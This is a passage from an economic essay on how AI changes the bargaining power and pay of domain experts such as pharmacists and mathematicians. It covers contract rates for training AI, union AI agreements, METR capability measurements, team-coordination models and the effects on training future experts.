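Experts can also earn money by training AI. CareerBuilder's *Staff Pharmacist* advertises a three-to-four-week contract with Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. The contract offers pharmacists $90 to $150 an hour to write realistic tasks from their work. Checking AI's work can pay less. Remotive's *[Hiring] Pharmacy Expert @Mercor* lists $55 to $65 an hour for licensed pharmacists who compare an AI grader's scores with their own.

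Lawyers get $100 to $150 an hour on the projects described in Mercor's *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*. Their tasks include flagging answers that state the law correctly but would still lose in court. Handshake, which recruits mainly graduate students and researchers, pays $30 to $125 an hour.

These rates seem good compared with pay in ordinary jobs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did such work through the platform micro1. In all four fields they earned more per hour than in their main jobs, though people who would have earned less had little reason to sign up. The premiums were also very uneven, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of about 0.38 within each field. If the average premium were $20 an hour, the premiums of two lawyers picked at random would differ by about $15 on average.

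The work is also insecure. Mercor's experts are independent contractors, and the company can end a project early. It has closed one of its pharmacist listings and now directs applicants there to *Biotechnology Expert*, a pool for people with experience in a different field.

The expert usually keeps no rights in what she produces. Handshake and the AI developers it works with own everything that people create in its programme. Mercor requires a confidentiality and inventions assignment agreement to protect its clients' intellectual property. An undated version of Mercor's *Terms of service* also bars workers from working directly for any client Mercor introduces them to, until two years after they leave, unless Mercor agrees. It also bars them from negotiating pay with the client. We would expect a middleman to want this control over client relationships, given Hart and Moore's argument.

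According to the research firm Sacra, 60–70% of what clients pay Mercor goes to the contractors, whose average earnings were above $85 an hour. At that split, a client pays roughly $120 to $140 for an hour that earns the contractor $85. But the contractors are paid by the hour, and the AI developer can keep selling what it learned from their work long after the contract ends.

A pharmacist hired to help build an AI model has little power to demand more money. If she refuses the work, the developer will hire another pharmacist, and the finished model will compete with her anyway. So it is reasonable for her to accept the money, even if pharmacists as a group lose far more than they earn from such work.

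Employees may get nothing extra when their employer uses records of their work to train a model. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call for laws against what they term "expertise theft". They want workers to own their capabilities and creative output, so that workers have more control over how AI developers and employers use them. They compare the present situation to the early days of music piracy, when technology changed faster than the law.

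I think the case for paying people is stronger than the case for treating all expertise as property. A song has an identifiable author, but the pharmacist learned her potassium threshold from textbooks, and thousands of others know it too. Her corrections to an AI system are easier to attribute to her, but her employer paid for the time she spent making them and perhaps for her training. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson leave open how a law would divide such claims. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) more modestly proposes telling experts how developers will use their knowledge and adjusting their pay to reflect its long-term value.

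### What unions have negotiated

Workers who can't bargain individually over AI may be able to do so together. In 2025, the American health care company Kaiser Permanente negotiated an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other workers. The alliance's first agreement with the company covered pharmacists, among others, as Columbus noted in *Celebrating the First National Agreement Between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance*.

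In *AI and Technology* (2025), Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions commit to telling workers in good time about technology that affects their roles, and describe human contact as essential to good care. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* explains that workers get a say at every stage, from choosing the problem to designing the tool and training staff. A small senior group sets the overall strategy, while thousands of teams in wards and clinics suggest uses for AI. The two sides had to negotiate when workers would be involved, and according to MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), participants did not even agree on what "inception" meant.

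Members ratified the contracts in April 2026. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) puts the raise at 21.5% over the life of the contracts, or about 30% on average with step increases and other factors. Since the unions bargained over many things at once, we can't tell whether any of the raise was a share of the expected gains from AI.

Other unions have concentrated on protecting jobs. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, quoted by AFT (2026), forbids layoffs of union members "as a direct result" of generative AI. This promise is valuable to current staff, but it doesn't oblige the university to replace those who leave, and most of the recent decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs has come from reduced hiring. The New York typesetters' agreement of 1974 also didn't require employers to replace workers who left.

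In British Columbia, a federation of unions says that employers refuse to negotiate over AI on the grounds that it is too new and changes too quickly (Phan Nay 2026, *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*). Yet a local film and theatre union already has AI protections in its contract, so such terms are evidently possible. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes that British law should require employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult their workers about it, or even negotiate.

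Workers would gain more from a right to refuse than from a right to information. In the earlier example, the pharmacist with an outside option of $225 loses $75 a day when AI turns her good job into a bad one, while the hospital gains only $25. If she or her union could veto the change, the hospital would have to pay more than it gains to win their consent.

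## How long can either side keep its advantage?

Most of the examples so far have assumed that AI supplies either domain expertise or implementation skill and then stops improving. If it later supplies the other as well, the person who gained from the first change may lose from the second. A union contract that protects a pharmacist or a programmer from AI runs for a few years, and AI may change a great deal in that time.

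### How far AI reaches into planning and checking

METR, which tests AI models, rates them by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, the longest horizon would grow tenfold, to nearly seven weeks of a person's work.

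The longest horizons are for tasks, mostly in software, whose answers a computer can check. Checkable answers also make training easier, because developers can reward a model each time it gets one right. They can't do that as quickly for a decision such as which problem to work on next.

METR therefore added some tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that even in software, agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

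Agents also manage much shorter tasks in real workplaces than on benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents' horizon inside OpenAI is therefore roughly a tenth of METR's figure. The difference is larger when the work must be reliable. Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply that the longest tasks agents complete 80% of the time are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, compared with nearly 27 hours in an estimate based on benchmark scores.

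Some of this difference may come from the choice of tasks, since researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible. But a pharmacist's requests are probably more like the researchers' requests than like benchmark tasks.

So far there is little evidence that people are handing planning over to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's agents by type of work. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Their output had grown in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

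The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, though. "Check digitalis orders against potassium" is five words and could matter more than the thousands of lines of code that follow. Anthropic's estimate that people make about 70% of planning decisions counts decisions instead, but it is an average over seven months, so it doesn't show a trend.

### When AI learned to prove theorems

Proving theorems is the central skill of a research mathematician, and AI acquired it quickly. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists the main results. In May, a language model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced ten AI-generated advances. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow,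 followed in September, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and neighbouring fields, nearly all before the October release. About 70% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. The survey spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Its designers call it an informal temperature check.

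The respondents disagreed about what work AI would leave for them. One expected the human role to shift from solving problems to explaining the solutions, which would make teaching more important. Another was spending less time on details and more on formulating problems, but thought AI might surpass people at that too within a year. Several cared most about understanding. A student who reads an AI-generated proof can check every step and still not know why the argument works, because she has not tried the approaches that fail.

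Their bargaining position has also changed. One respondent felt demoted "from collaborator to machine checker" after some professors asked them to check AI-generated proofs. Another worried that a university would compare a postdoc's grant with an AI budget one-twentieth its size.

Choosing a good problem may now be worth more, but it has also become harder to profit from. One laboratory told a visiting student about its unfinished work, and the student later sent the laboratory's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Other respondents said they had stopped sharing ideas or listing open questions in their papers. Similarly, if a pharmacist explains her idea for an alert before the hospital has agreed to pay her, the hospital may be able to build it with a coding agent and need nothing more from her.

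Established mathematicians have less to fear from AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls it a fantastic tool for someone at his stage of career, and he has used it to prove new theorems and write software.

Mathematicians may have lost their advantage early because computers can check proofs. Nobody can check as quickly whether a potassium threshold is right for one hospital's patients, so pharmacists may keep theirs longer. But mathematics shows that, within a year, AI can go from helping with an expert's central task to doing it.

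### Four reasons domain expertise may last

In the July talk that Markus' Academy summarised, Luis Garicano defines the "autonomy threshold" as the level of ability at which AI can do a task alone. Cruise control is below the threshold, so it helps the driver, while a self-driving car is above it and replaces the driver. The threshold is higher for messier work.

Unrecorded local knowledge makes work messier. For example, a pharmacist may know that the surgeons ignore alerts on Mondays because a new rota leaves them short-staffed, which no database records. Garicano adds that people often share what they know only with someone they trust.

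Local knowledge may already offer less protection in workplaces that keep good records. OpenAI's researchers report that agents are excellent at fixing problems with the company's own research systems. Fewer people now go to the sessions where colleagues used to help them, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents can read those systems' code and logs, but surgeons seldom write down why they ignored an alert. A fair test would be to give an AI system access to a hospital's records and messages and have it write alert rules. If doctors overrode those rules no more often than an experienced pharmacist's, and patients did equally well, the pharmacist's local knowledge would no longer protect her much.

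Domain experts may also keep bargaining power because someone has to answer for mistakes. Suppose a hospital pays a pharmacist $100,000 a year to check AI-generated alert rules, and without her it would face one extra $1 million claim every twenty years, or $50,000 a year on average. If an insurer covered that risk for $60,000 a year, the hospital would save $40,000 a year by doing without her. If insurers sold policies at such prices and regulators accepted them, that would be strong evidence that responsibility for mistakes does not give experts lasting protection. At present, an insurer may not know whether to expect one claim in twenty years or one in two, and would charge more because of that uncertainty.

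Trust may lead a patient to want a pharmacist's advice even if an insurer would pay for AI's mistakes. Garicano argues that when people can't judge an outcome, they judge the process. A patient on a new blood thinner can't tell whether the dose is right, so she may judge the advice by whether a qualified person listened to her. One could test this by offering patients a choice between AI's advice and a pharmacist's, labeled and at the same price. If most chose AI for serious decisions as well as trivial ones, trust would not protect the pharmacist's advantage for long.

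Finally, somebody must decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more patient in danger. Pharmacology alone can't settle that, and the decision belongs to the hospital, so a manager or a committee of doctors could make it without the pharmacist. She is useful here as long as she understands the choice better than they do.

If AI systems regularly proposed goals that experts accepted unchanged and still approved of years later, that would be evidence against this last reason. METR's experiment with AI-designed tests is a small version of this, and AI has failed it so far. That result could change with the next few models, so planning a forty-year career around it would be unwise.

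### Teams of people against better AI

People may also keep an advantage because they are good at different things and can work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a group keeps working as it grows.

In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score 1 and 9. A team's competence depends on its average skill at each task:

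competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

Under the formula, weakness at either task lowers overall competence, so a coder or a writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5. Pay rises from 1.49 per person in coder-only teams to 4.13 in mixed teams, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI agent. A programmer and a pharmacist gain from working together in much the same way.

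Suppose an AI agent scores 2 at both tasks and coordinates as well as these people do. It is more competent than any of them alone, but every copy has the same weaknesses, so a team of copies also has a competence of 2. Firms can run as many copies as they like, so competition lowers the price of output until an AI team only covers its costs. Under Imas and colleagues' formulas, each coder and writer in a mixed human team would then earn 2.5, compared with 1 for a copy of the AI. A coder who left to work only with AI agents would earn about 2. So the two specialists are still better off together, though AI has cut their pay by about 40%.

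If the AI's scores rose to 4, the specialists would earn 1.25, and at 5 they would earn no more than it costs to run a copy. So people can earn more than it costs to run an AI that is more competent than any one of them, but only until it is as competent as their team.

Coordination limits how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example, the best number of workers is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

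Coders and writers have a coordination score of 0.75, which makes six the best team size. Some people are worse than everyone else at both coding and writing but score 0.97 for coordination. Adding one of them to each team raises the best size to seven, and these coordinators earn 2.41.

The best size for a firm made up only of AI agents with a score of 0.95 would be 34 agents. At a score of 1 or more, the size limit disappears, and a single large AI firm could suddenly drive out human firms. Copies of a model might reach that score because they can pass on everything they know about a piece of work, while people have to summarise it in meetings.

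Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing over work. Current agents may do better. The economists also stress that they are describing what follows from their assumptions, not making a forecast. Their example suggests that human teams would be losing the advantage that protects them in this model if companies began to get much more out of a hundred agents working together than out of a hundred working separately.

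### Where the next experts will come from

Even if experts keep their advantage, they eventually retire, and their successors have often learned by doing implementation work. One mathematician in the survey got a first publication because an older student needed someone to do a simple but tedious calculation. AI could now do that calculation easily, but by doing it the mathematician also gained a mentor who helped throughout the doctorate.

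In such arrangements, the junior exchanges work for training. Suppose a firm pays a trainee $25,000 a year for routine work worth $60,000, and an expert spends $30,000 worth of time teaching her. The firm gains $5,000. If AI can do the same work for $20,000, the trainee's work is worth no more than that to the firm. Even if she worked for nothing, the firm would lose $10,000 by training her.

She might be willing to pay the $10,000 if the training would raise her later earnings by much more. But she may not have the money, and a bank can't repossess what she learns if she defaults on a loan. Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have studied this kind of agreement between one expert and one novice, first in general and then with AI. The agreement is hard to enforce because neither the novice nor a court can easily tell whether the expert has taught everything he promised. This can make training inefficient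 even without AI.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) extends the problem to a whole economy. In its model, each expert works with several novices, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for. Skill spreads because the best experts pass theirs on to more than one person.

Suppose two experts with a skill level of 100 each employ four novices. AI takes over half of the novices' work, so each expert needs only two. The other four novices find jobs with two weaker experts, at a level of 60, who can now operate because novices are easier to hire. All eight novices still have jobs, and total output rises. But half of them now learn from the weaker experts, so the next generation has an average skill of 80 instead of 100 and will pass on less to the generation after it.

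The loss in Ide's model can therefore occur without any fall in entry-level employment, so it is hard to detect in junior hiring statistics that don't record whom each junior works for. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

AI can also have the opposite effect in the model. If it saves the two excellent experts enough supervision time for each to run twice as many projects, each will again need four novices, and nobody's training gets worse. If it creates new tasks for novices, the best experts may take on even more of them. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of training better than these gains.

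Existing experts may benefit when AI does novices' work. It makes the experts' skill more valuable, and having fewer well-trained successors means they face less competition later. They also have little reason to worry about the effect on training, because it mostly harms people who haven't yet started their careers.

This scarcity develops slowly, however. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, 25 of whom retire each year, and the number of newcomers falls from 25 to 15 a year. After ten years it still has 900 experts. A 10% shortage might earn those who remain a decent raise, but only if AI can't do their work by then. With time horizons doubling in less than four months, AI could easily become able to do that work before the shortage develops.

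AI might also replace some of the teaching. *Training for Obsolescence* (Peterson, 2025) cites randomised trials in which pupils with AI tutors made large gains in subjects such as mathematics and English, sometimes equal to one or two years of ordinary schooling. One of the young mathematicians found AI at least as helpful as an academic adviser, and another could now get a question answered without waiting for a meeting.

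But Peterson also cites studies in which students did worse after they lost access to the tool. Several mathematicians had noticed this in themselves. One said that each time they let AI explain an argument, working through the next one alone became harder. Another avoided AI for that reason and watched students who used it publish more papers.

AI may be most useful for teaching the skills it will soon replace. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help to teach a set of skills, and used a language model to rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work over the next five to ten years. In roughly 69% of pairs of skills, the one that AI would help more to teach was also the one it would replace more easily. Skills with fixed procedures and checkable answers tended to rank high on both measures. The educators expected AI to help much less in teaching skills such as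 perseverance and ethical reasoning.

Twenty volunteers and a language model's guesses are weak evidence, but the result is plausible. An AI tutor teaches textbook facts well, and a programmer can get those same facts from AI. But a student pharmacist still has to spend time with the surgeons to find out why they ignore her alerts.
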